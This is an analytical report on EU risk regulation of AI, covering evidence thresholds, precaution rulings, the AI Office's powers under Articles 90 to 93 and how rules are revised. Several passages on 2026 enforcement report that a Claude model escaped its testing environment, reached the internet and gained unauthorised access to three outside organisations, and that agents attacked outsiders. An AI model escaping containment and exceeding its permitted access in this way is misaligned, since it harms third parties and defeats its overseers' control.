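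Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that risk regulation tends to sideline harms that are hard to measure. It works best on problems that officials can quantify, like the concentration of a toxic chemical, and struggles with a requirement that an AI system be fair. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. Risk analysis also adds up effects across a population, so a small benefit to many people can mask a severe harm to a few.

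Even measurable harms involve political choices that look technical. Toxicologists' habit of dividing a safe animal dose by 100 is a judgement about how much caution people deserve. Kaminski warns that when experts make such choices, the public may not notice, and regulators can spend years looking for a scientific answer to a political question. The price of €2,000 for a wrongful rejection would also be a political choice that looked technical once it was in a technical standard.

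Kaminski accepts that some risk regulation is qualitative and may fit AI well enough. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, and *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* go further, describing a law built mainly around risk as a weak way to protect rights. Courts have long decided discrimination cases against employers without first agreeing on a unit for measuring discrimination. But they usually do so after someone has complained, and rejected applicants seldom know that a tool made a mistake. A duty to test the tool beforehand can catch errors that nobody would have reported, so testing requirements and lawsuits work better together.

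### Who chose the risks?

If harms to rights are hard to measure, the list of high-risk uses must be based on something other than measurement. Grozdanovski and De Cooman looked for the evidence behind the Commission's proposal and found that it had little influence. The main public source was a 2020 consultation that drew 1,216 replies from 49 countries, with almost 60% of the replies coming from five countries. Respondents who wrote comments generally preferred separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed one law for all sectors.

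The consultation asked people whether they agreed with the Commission's definition of "high-risk", not what they thought the term should mean. About 22% agreed, 5% disagreed, and 63% gave no answer. Grozdanovski and De Cooman suspect that the Commission had already chosen its definition and wanted confirmation.

They could not see the external study the Commission ordered or attend its closed expert workshops, so they may have missed some evidence. A consultation also collects opinions from people who choose to reply, and following it more closely would not have shown which systems hurt people. The Commission's own impact assessment supports their conclusion better, because in it the Commission admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce.

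The weak evidence matters less for enforcement than it might seem. An authority that finds an unregistered hiring tool doesn't have to show that hiring tools are dangerous, because legislators have already put them on the list. The provider can try to show that its own system is exempt, but it can't dispute whether hiring belongs on the list. The drawback is that harmful uses outside the list may escape most duties.

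### More risk-based or less?

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the categories have little empirical support and calls them largely arbitrary. He also agrees with Kaminski that risk regulation fits fundamental rights badly, since an action either violates a right or it doesn't. But his main remedy is to make the Act more risk-based. CCIA Europe, a computer industry association whose members would benefit from lighter rules, supported the research, though Ebers describes the work as independent.

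One of Ebers's objections is that the Act ignores benefits. A neural network might detect a disease more accurately than a simple set of rules, even though nobody can explain its decisions. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer show that the benefit of such an opaque system outweighs its risk. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, but argues that officials should apply the Act as if it did, because legislators wanted a proportionate law. The wording of Article 9 only partly supports this reading, since negotiators left out Parliament's clause on benefits.

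Ebers also wants authorities to consider the actual risk of each system rather than rely on a fixed list. Under such a list, a care robot that talks to elderly people may pose many risks but escape most duties because it isn't a medical device, while the provider of a harmless tool may have to argue that it isn't high-risk. Case-by-case assessment would classify products more accurately, but it could require authorities to estimate the risk of every system before they enforce anything, much as OSHA had to do for each substance after the benzene decision.

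*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from climate science for such case-by-case assessments. An assessor describes a realistic scenario and examines the hazard, exposure, vulnerability and existing protections. Under this method, the hiring tool could be riskier in a town with one large employer than in a city with hundreds, because a rejected applicant in the town has fewer other places to apply.

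The assessor then checks whether a risk category fits the scenario, using a formula adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I is how much the category's rules interfere with the system's purpose, and C is how important it is to protect the competing value. W₁ and W₂ are the general importance of the purpose and the value. For I, Novelli and colleagues assign 16 to a ban, 4 to the high-risk category, 2 to limited risk and 1 to minimal risk. They use the same numbers for C, from major to light. The rules are proportionate if the result is between 1 and 4, too soft if it is below 1, and too strict if it is above 4. This resembles ALARP, since the burden may exceed the benefit but not by too much.

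Suppose an assessor gives efficient recruitment a weight of 2 and equality a weight of 4, and calls the threat to equality severe, which scores 4. The result for the high-risk category is (4 × 2) / (4 × 4), or 0.5. That result means the high-risk rules are too lenient for the tool, and the only stricter category is a ban. If the assessor instead calls the threat moderate, which scores 2, the result is 1 and the tool can stay on sale under the high-risk rules.

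Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix the value of fundamental rights in advance and say that assessors could compare them without numbers. Their worked examples use a score of 8, which isn't on their scale. The formula records the assessor's values but can't justify them. The scenarios are probably more useful, because an authority can ask a provider why it ignored one, such as the town with one employer.

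### What an enforcer can point to

Each rule gives an authority a different kind of fact to build a case on.

| Rule | What the authority can point to | The provider's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A measurement above the limit | The measurement is unreliable |
| As far as possible | Any further step that would have reduced the risk | The step was impossible, or went beyond the state of the art |
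| ALARP | A further step whose cost was not grossly disproportionate | The cost was too high |
| Cost-benefit | A further step worth more than it cost | The authority put too high a price on the harm |
| Article 9 | A feasible design change the provider left out, or a missing metric or threshold | The change was not feasible or appropriate |
| Code of Practice | A gap between the provider's own criteria and its conduct, or a poor justification | The model never reached the tier |

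A fixed limit is the easiest rule to enforce when the harm is frequent, as wrongful rejections are. It is nearly useless for rare disasters, because of the testing problem in the battery example. ALARP depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In Britain, an employer accused of breaching such a duty must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. The European Commission challenged the British approach as too lenient before the Court of Justice. Novelli and colleagues recount that the Court dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not clearly identified the legal standard that Britain had failed to meet.

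The differences are larger for harms that have no agreed unit. An authority can't measure damage to democracy against a limit or compare it convincingly with a cost in euros. It can still show that a provider knew of a feasible design change that would have made its chatbot less manipulative and didn't make it. A rule about feasible measures therefore lets an authority allege a breach without first putting a number on the harm, though Fraser and Bello y Villarino had good reason to worry that a duty with no clear stopping point would burden companies.

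## How much evidence a regulator needs before acting

A regulator usually has to prove a breach only near the end of a case. Long before that, it must decide whether it knows enough to demand documents, test a product or stop its sale. The evidence threshold is the minimum evidence of possible harm it needs to use one of these powers.

How much evidence a regulator needs is a separate question from who bears the burden of proof. In many countries, a police officer may stop someone on reasonable suspicion, while a court may convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The state bears the burden in both situations but needs much less evidence for the stop. Suppose two safety laws both require the regulator to justify restricting a pesticide. A few worrying studies will not be enough under a law that requires proof that the pesticide kills bees, but they may be enough under one that requires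 only a well-founded doubt about safety.

Garnett and Parsons place precaution between two limits. Below the lower limit there is only speculation, and an authority should not act. Above the upper limit, scientists know enough for an ordinary risk assessment. They found that both limits were unclear and varied in practice. The EU courts have been trying to locate the lower limit for more than twenty years.

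### What the EU courts require

In 1998 EU ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that a related human medicine would stop working. Nobody had proved that this had harmed a patient. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the practice posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the concern.

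The manufacturer sued and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), where the EU's lower court held that an authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. But it may act before the harm is proven or people fall ill, as long as the data available at the time adequately support the risk. The ministers could even depart from their own committee's advice, provided their reasons were of comparable scientific quality.

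*Fidenato* (2017) involved a higher threshold. Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, grew a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised but Italy had banned by emergency decree. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, had found nothing in Italy's evidence to change its view that the maize was safe, so Italy relied on precaution. But EU law on genetically modified food allows emergency measures only where a serious risk is "evident". The Court of Justice held that the precautionary principle could not lower that requirement, partly because the maize had already passed a full scientific assessment before sale. Since 2015, EU law has also let governments ban such crops without evidence of danger, for reasons like farm policy or land use.

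The threshold was lower in the litigation over neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant and reach bees in pollen and nectar. EFSA had found high risks to honeybees from some uses of three of these substances and could not finish assessing other uses because data were missing. Fifteen national governments favoured restrictions, eight opposed them and four abstained, so the decision fell to the European Commission. It imposed the restrictions in 2013, and Bayer and Syngenta challenged them in court.

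Pesticide law lets the Commission review an approval when new knowledge gives "indications" that a substance no longer meets the conditions. The lower court ruled in 2018 that the Commission bore the burden of proof but could meet it with solid evidence that might "reasonably raise doubts" about whether the insecticides still qualified, without resolving the scientific uncertainty. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021, eight years after the restrictions began.

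On the same day in 2018, the lower court annulled most of a similar restriction on fipronil, another insecticide, because the Commission had not examined the likely consequences of acting and not acting, although its own guidance on precaution required it to. So a regulator with enough evidence of harm can still lose in court if it skips a later step.

The wording of each law seems to explain part of the difference between the maize and the bee cases, since "evident" requires much more proof than "indications". The science also differed, because EFSA saw no new danger in the maize but several in the insecticides. In *Fidenato*, though, the judges did not assess the Italian studies, because they only had to decide which legal test applied. That decision was enough to defeat Italy's reliance on precaution.

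Some differences between rulings don't come from the wording. Eleven weeks after *Pfizer*, the same court struck down the withdrawal of several slimming drugs in *Artegodan*, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to withdraw them. The judges added that the withdrawal would have failed anyway, because experts had changed their criteria for judging the drugs without any new data. This is hard to reconcile with *Pfizer*, where ministers could override their own experts. The scholars Anne-May Janssen and Marjolein van Asselt found inconsistencies across the rulings after *Pfizer*. *Handling Uncertain Risks* (2016) takes up their work and warns that precaution could become "an empty tool".

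Garnett and Parsons assessed the judges more favorably, but they were comparing them with legislators, so both assessments could be right. A company or regulator preparing a case would care more about consistency between rulings, and the critics seem to have better evidence on that.

### Acting too early or too late

A regulator can restrict a product that turns out to be harmless (a false alarm) or leave a harmful one on sale (a missed danger). Requiring less evidence before acting leads to more false alarms and fewer missed dangers.

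If officials could estimate the probability p that a product is harmful, they could work out where the threshold should be. Let C be the cost of a needless restriction and L the loss if they fail to prevent the harm. Acting is the better choice when the expected loss from doing nothing is larger than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

Suppose needlessly withdrawing an AI model would cost €100 million, and the accident the model might cause would cost €100 billion. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the probability of the accident is above about one in 1,000. If an extra €1 million safeguard would prevent the same accident, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000.

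The formula is of little use when nobody knows p. For the new model described earlier, experts' estimates ran from one in a million to one in a hundred, and both thresholds lie inside that range. The formula does support the more modest conclusion that a law should require less evidence for cheap, reversible measures than for expensive, permanent ones. A one-month suspension costs less than a ban, and testers can use the month to learn more.

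Opponents of precaution argue that low thresholds will produce many false alarms. Garnett and Parsons cite a review of 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from the United States and Europe, which judged all but four to be real risks or cases where "the jury is still out". The review concluded that fear of false alarms was no reason to avoid precaution. Its original version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues, 2007), listed the four as the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In the swine flu campaign, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Saccharin carried American cancer warnings for over two decades because it caused tumours in rats, but later research found that the mechanism did not apply to people.

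Hansen and colleagues found their 88 cases by searching the science policy literature for claims of false alarms and by interviewing experts on regulation. Four of the 88 complaints held up, but because the sample includes only cases that somebody had complained about, that share doesn't measure how often precautionary measures are mistaken. Estimating that rate would require a list of every such measure an authority had taken over a period, including those nobody criticised.

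How the cases were collected could bias the result either way. Critics of precaution presumably chose the examples they thought most damaging, so a low success rate among those examples counts against them. But critics can overlook a false alarm, such as when a company quietly drops a harmless product. Many cases were also not classified as real risks. Some had never led to regulation, so they could not be regulatory false alarms, and the undecided cases might still turn out to be mistakes. A ban can keep a case undecided for a long time, because people stop using the product and researchers lose the data that might have cleared it.

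The review is good evidence that many famous examples of overreaction are wrong or unproven. It can't establish that false alarms are rare, and it doesn't measure what the four mistakes or the undecided cases cost.

### From suspicion to recall in the AI Act

The evidence the European Commission needs varies a good deal from step to step as it escalates a case against a model provider under Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act.

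| Step | What officials or scientists must know | Must they have evidence of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Grounds for suspicion, or none if the alert is about the category |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to check compliance | No |
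| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers were insufficient, or there are systemic risks to investigate | No |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern | Yes, but not proof |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Not stated |
| Urgent interim measure (implementing act of July 2026) | At first sight, the provider has broken the Act, and there is an urgent risk of serious damage | Evidence of a risk and of a breach |

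The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can start the process with a formal alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" a concrete and identifiable risk. Experts who feared a powerful model only because nobody understood it would not meet that standard. They could still send an alert that the model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, which depend on its capabilities. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Commission can also begin on its own initiative, without an alert.

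The Commission can request information whenever it needs it to assess compliance, even about a model that has never caused any trouble. The panel can also have the Commission request information on its behalf, but it must substantiate the request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work.

The evaluation step comes closest to treating uncertainty as a reason to act. In the European Commission's text of Article 92, "insufficient" information is itself a ground for testing, so a provider that answers vaguely gives the AI Office grounds to examine the model itself. The missing information is about compliance, though, and not necessarily about harm. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. This ground applies only to models in the systemic-risk category, but it sets no level of suspicion.

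For an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs the model, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. A regulator with this access can produce much of the evidence that OSHA lacked for benzene.

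Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. "Concern" is less than proof, but "serious" excludes minor problems, and "substantiated" means that officials must be able to point to findings. This is probably stricter than the test in the bee cases, which required evidence that raised reasonable doubts. The Commission doesn't have to meet the "serious and substantiated" standard to tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. It can't use this simpler power to enforce the Article 55 duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it can fine a provider for breaking them.

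A recall has no evidence threshold of its own. Article 93 requires serious concern only for risk-reducing measures, and other measures need only meet the general condition of necessity. Read literally, this lets the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to require an extra safeguard, the reverse of what the cost formula recommends. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because proportionality requires stronger reasons for a harsher measure, and under *Pfizer* a measure based on an uncertain harm needs adequate scientific support. The lack of a specific threshold may still help the Commission when a provider refuses access, because a missing evaluation doesn't automatically rule out a restriction.

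Interim measures are the Act's nearest equivalent to the provisional bans of food law. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" infringement, meaning one that appears likely on a first examination. Food law allows a ban when a possible harm is scientifically uncertain, but the AI rules also require the Commission to point to a duty that the provider seems to have broken. The Commission therefore could not suspend a fully compliant model just because nobody knew whether it was dangerous. The Act itself doesn't mention interim measures against model providers, so a provider might argue that an implementing act cannot create so strong a power.

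### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Office started with the step that requires the least evidence. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

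In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained the European Commission's questions to AI developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It sent no request to some leading developers because officials had already been in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can receive another request, and only then risks a fine for not replying.

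None of this required evidence of harm, but two incidents had made the security questions pressing. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that later led to California's lawsuit. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information about these incidents from both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.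 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had taken no formal step beyond sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Nobody has reported an evaluation, a panel alert or an interim measure. Opening proceedings would start a process that can end in a fine, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

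The Commission may have more trouble with the Act's scope than with its evidence thresholds. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exclusion applies, even strong evidence about what the agents did wouldn't matter.

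People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it should not protect a company that was testing a model it already sold. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a company could reply that that phrase refers to planned trials, not an escape.

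The companies' best argument is that Article 55 binds providers of models, and a company becomes the provider of a particular model only when it puts that model on the EU market. On that reading, "development" might cover only risks that a marketed model carries over from its training. The outcome probably depends on facts that aren't public, such as which model versions were involved and whether they were on sale in the EU at the time.

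### Wording or staff?

A rival explanation for the slow escalation is that regulators lack staff and the wording of their powers hardly matters. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Some governments were also late to set up the national authorities that supervise AI systems. In a country without an authority, nobody can use the power to evaluate a system on "sufficient reason", however low that threshold may be.

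Either caution or understaffing could explain the events of 2026. Requests for information need little evidence and little labour, so a cautious office and an understaffed one would both start with them. Evaluations are a better test because they need little evidence but many skilled people. If staffing were the main obstacle, the Office would hold back from evaluations even where the law allowed them.

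In October the Office judged the voluntary documents insufficient, then sent questions instead of starting an evaluation. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model for compliance only when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Voluntary documents don't count, so the Office had to make a formal request first. The other route, investigating systemic risks, seems to have been open if the models were in scope. The Office may have avoided it because of staffing, legal doubt or a preference for dialogue.

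If an evaluation took six people three months, a unit of 36 could do at most 24 a year if it did nothing else. That is about the number of models that had passed the computing threshold by 2025. At that rate, the unit couldn't examine every powerful model after every update, but it would have enough staff to examine two companies' models after a serious incident. The Commission may also appoint outside experts if they are sufficiently independent of the provider.

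The wording of a threshold and a regulator's capacity also affect each other. A low threshold saves labour because officials have less to establish before they act, and a duty on companies to supply evidence moves some of the work to them, though somebody still has to check what they send. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to use the whole range of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also asked for more capacity to verify companies' claims, such as how much computing power they use and how their models perform in tests. The signatories treated staffing and enforcement as parts of one problem, which seems right, because a regulator can't reach "serious and substantiated concern" without people able to substantiate it.

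### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can improve suddenly, before scientists have studied the risks. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for conclusive evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready. The report points to two ways of easing the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which protective measures new evidence will trigger, or developers can provide evidence of safety before release.

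Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding a great deal of evidence before any regulation leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They don't object to evidence itself, but part of their argument is that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Developers choose what to disclose, researchers often depend on the industry for money or access, some harms are easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms leave no record. A high threshold for acting makes this bias worse.

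Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. They conclude that governments should first adopt "evidence-seeking" policies, and they list 15 goals, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving outside auditors access. Such policies require much less evidence than a ban, because their purpose is to find out whether there is a problem.

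The historical examples have the same weakness as the 88 alleged false alarms, because somebody selected them. Tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be dangerous, so the calls for more research look cynical in hindsight. The same calls would have looked reasonable for saccharin. An industry's interest in delay is a reason to examine its arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to learn and adapt. They argue that drastic restrictions based on speculative dangers could themselves do harm, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies and making society less resilient. Their case is strongest for harms that appear gradually and can be repaired, and weaker for a sudden disaster, which may itself be the first clear evidence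 of the danger. One danger is also no longer speculative, since AI agents escaped their tests and attacked outsiders in 2026.

The two sides disagree less about gathering evidence than about restricting products. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty and support incident reporting, so both positions are compatible with Articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission request information and test models without first showing harm. The public learned of the July incidents because the companies disclosed them. If the Act doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, its duty to report serious incidents may not apply then either, and the EU would depend on companies to volunteer evidence about their most experimental models.

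## How rules change when knowledge changes

If a regulator restricts an AI model on thin evidence, and a year of testing then shows that the model is safe or far more dangerous than expected, someone has to change the rule. EU law offers three main ways to do this, which differ in who must start the process and what evidence is required.

| Kind of change | Who starts it | Evidence needed | If nobody acts |
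|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a provisional measure | The authority that adopted the measure, which has a duty to review it | New information about the uncertain harm | The measure stays |
| Update of a list or threshold by delegated act | The European Commission, mostly at its own discretion | Whatever the law specifies, such as a risk as great as those already listed | The list or threshold stays |
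| Full amendment | The Commission, by proposing it to the European Parliament and the national governments | None fixed by law, but a political majority | The law stays |

In all three cases, the existing rule stays in force if nobody acts, whereas a rule or approval with a sunset date ends on that date unless somebody renews it.

### The duty to review

Article 7 of the General Food Law requires authorities to review a provisional measure within a period that depends on the danger and on the kind of scientific information that is missing. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and plant health measures imposes a similar duty. It lets a government act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but requires the government to look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period.

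The WTO has enforced this duty at least once. Japan required exporters to test its fumigation treatment against a fruit moth separately on each variety of apple, cherry and other produce. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan had waited too long to review the requirement, although the duty had existed for only about four years. The Appellate Body took into account how easily Japan could have collected the missing data. When data are harder to get, a government can presumably wait much longer.

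The EU banned growth hormones in cattle during the 1980s and extended the ban to imported meat in 1989. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based it on a risk assessment. The studies the EU relied on showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but did not examine the residues people eat in meat. The EU had not defended the ban as a provisional measure. It kept the ban after the ruling, and the United States put 100% tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

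In 2003 the EU changed the legal basis of the ban. It banned oestradiol permanently because its scientists considered it a proven carcinogen, and it banned the other five hormones provisionally on the ground that the evidence was incomplete. The EU had moved from a risk argument to uncertainty framing for five of the six hormones, but importers faced the same ban. In 2008 the Appellate Body overturned an earlier finding against the provisional bans but could not decide whether they were lawful. The two sides settled the dispute with a larger duty-free quota for untreated beef, and the provisional bans are still in force after 23 years.

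Nobody had much reason to finish the research, because European consumers and farmers were content with the ban and American exporters had obtained a quota that didn't depend on new studies. A duty to review seems to work better when somebody loses from delay. British farmers and their government pressed hard for an end to the EU's 1996 ban on British beef, which the EU relaxed in 1999 and lifted in 2006 as the cattle epidemic receded. Review can also make a rule stricter. In 2018 the EU extended its 2013 restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides to all outdoor uses, after its food safety agency completed further assessments.

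### Pesticide approvals that outlive their dates

The EU approves an active substance in pesticides for at most ten years and can renew the approval for up to 15. The General Court, the EU's lower court, explained in *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025) that legislators limited these periods so that substances that might prove too dangerous do not stay on the market. If, for reasons beyond a company's control, the authorities have not decided on its renewal application by the expiry date, Article 17 of the pesticide regulation requires the Commission to extend the approval.

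The history of glyphosate, the weedkiller in the French criminal case described earlier, shows how far this exception can stretch.

| Date | What happened to glyphosate's approval |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | First approval, due to expire in June 2012 |
| 2011 | New list of approved substances, with expiry in December 2015 |
| October 2015 | Extended to June 2016 |
| June 2016 | Extended to December 2017 at the latest |
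| December 2017 | Renewed to December 2022 |
| December 2022 | Extended to December 2023 |
| November 2023 | Renewed to December 2033 |

A ten-year approval thus lasted more than 15 years before the first renewal. Other substances had their approvals extended more times. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), the contested extensions were the fifth for boscalid and the sixth for dimoxystrobin, both fungicides. The campaign group PAN Europe, which brought the dimoxystrobin case, counts that extension as the seventh in *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026).

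Aurelia Stiftung, a German association that protects bees, asked the Commission to review the 2022 glyphosate extension. It argued that the manufacturers had caused part of the delay by submitting incomplete data. The Commission refused, reasoning that the application had been complete enough to accept, that requests for more data are normal, and that the volume of research on glyphosate had slowed the authorities.

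On 19 November 2025 the General Court annulled that refusal. The dispute was partly about translation. The French version of Article 17 refers to reasons independent of the applicant's "intent", while the English version refers to its "control". The judges rejected a test based on intent because it would favour the company over health and the environment. The Commission must instead look at the causes of each delay. A company that meets every deadline may still have contributed to the delay, for example by sending poor data.

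The judges found that the Commission had never properly checked whether glyphosate's manufacturers had caused the delay, but they did not find that the manufacturers had caused it. Glyphosate stayed on the market because the contested extension had already run out and the Commission had renewed the approval. The ruling matters for later extensions, which must be provisional and exceptional, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*.

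It is unclear how much the Commission has changed its practice. In *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*, PAN Europe, a party to the dispute, complains that the Commission still proposes extensions for numerous substances, including some that the food safety agency has identified as disrupting hormones. PAN Europe acknowledges that the Commission now justifies extensions case by case, which is roughly what the judges asked for. A justified extension still keeps the product on sale, as an automatic one does.

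Delay preserved the status quo in both cases, keeping the hormones banned and the pesticides on sale. An extension also suspends part of the company's burden of proof, because the company can keep selling its product while the authorities decide, without having shown again that it is safe.

### Updating the AI Act's lists and thresholds

Without food law's provisional measures, the AI Act relies mainly on updating powers and scheduled reviews.

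Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*), the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight areas already on the list, such as education or employment, and poses a risk at least as great as that of the listed uses. The Commission must consider how widely people use the system, whether they can opt out, whether they can reverse its decisions, and what benefits it brings. It must also consider harm that has already happened and "significant concerns" about likely harm, which reports to the authorities can demonstrate. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

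Under this comparative test, the Commission has to explain why a debt-collection system is as risky as, say, a hiring tool, but nobody has to calculate the probability that the system harms someone. The test doesn't cover dangerous uses outside the eight areas, which need a full amendment however strong the evidence is.

The Commission has apparently been unable to use its Article 7 power so far, because that article belongs to the part of the Act whose start date legislators postponed in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, that part applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. The delegation of power initially runs for five years from August 2024, so the Commission would have only 20 months to use it before the first period ends, although it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the governments object. Either can also block an individual delegated act within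 three months, or six if they extend the deadline.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to update the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission does not need evidence of harm to do this, and it can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The power has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has not changed the threshold.

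*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that models now gain much of their ability from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation when people use them. Rules that depend only on the scale of training will therefore probably miss some capable models, which is a reason to revisit them. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate such models individually, which reduces the problem but takes staff time for each one.

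### What the first yearly review found

The Act also sets a timetable for reviews, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page. Every year the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must consider new areas for the high-risk list and evaluate the AI Office, and by August 2029 it must report on the whole Act. The yearly review does not cover the computing threshold, although that is probably the number in the Act that will become outdated first. The reviews have no sunset dates attached, so the rules stay in force even if the Commission finishes late.

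The Commission sent the first yearly review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to the other institutions on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It had consulted national governments, received 547 replies to a public consultation, and examined 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD compiles from news reports. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest was almost a year old when the review appeared.

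The Commission first sorted the incidents and found that almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. It set aside hypothetical incidents that had caused no harm by the time of the report, and examined about 30% of the total in more detail. It concluded that the threshold for adding a high-risk use was a "demonstrable and comparable risk", not novelty or public concern. That is a reasonable reading of Article 7, but leaving out hypothetical incidents biases the analysis towards harm that has already happened. Article 7 also allows the Commission to consider well-documented concerns about future harm.

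It recommended no change to the high-risk list but flagged several uses for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, debt collection and political disinformation. Most therapy chatbots fit none of the listed uses, and health care is not one of the eight areas, so regulating them as high-risk would probably take a full amendment.

The review's conclusion is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the Commission treated respondents who skipped the question about the lists as satisfied with them. About 20% of respondents wanted additions to the high-risk uses or areas, but nobody knows how many of the others had a view. Second, the reasoning about evidence is partly circular. Some respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration control, and the Commission declined because there was no empirical evidence that high-risk duties would fail to protect people. Those duties had not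 started, so no such evidence could exist. Postponing the duties to December 2027 also delays the experience that later reviews would need.

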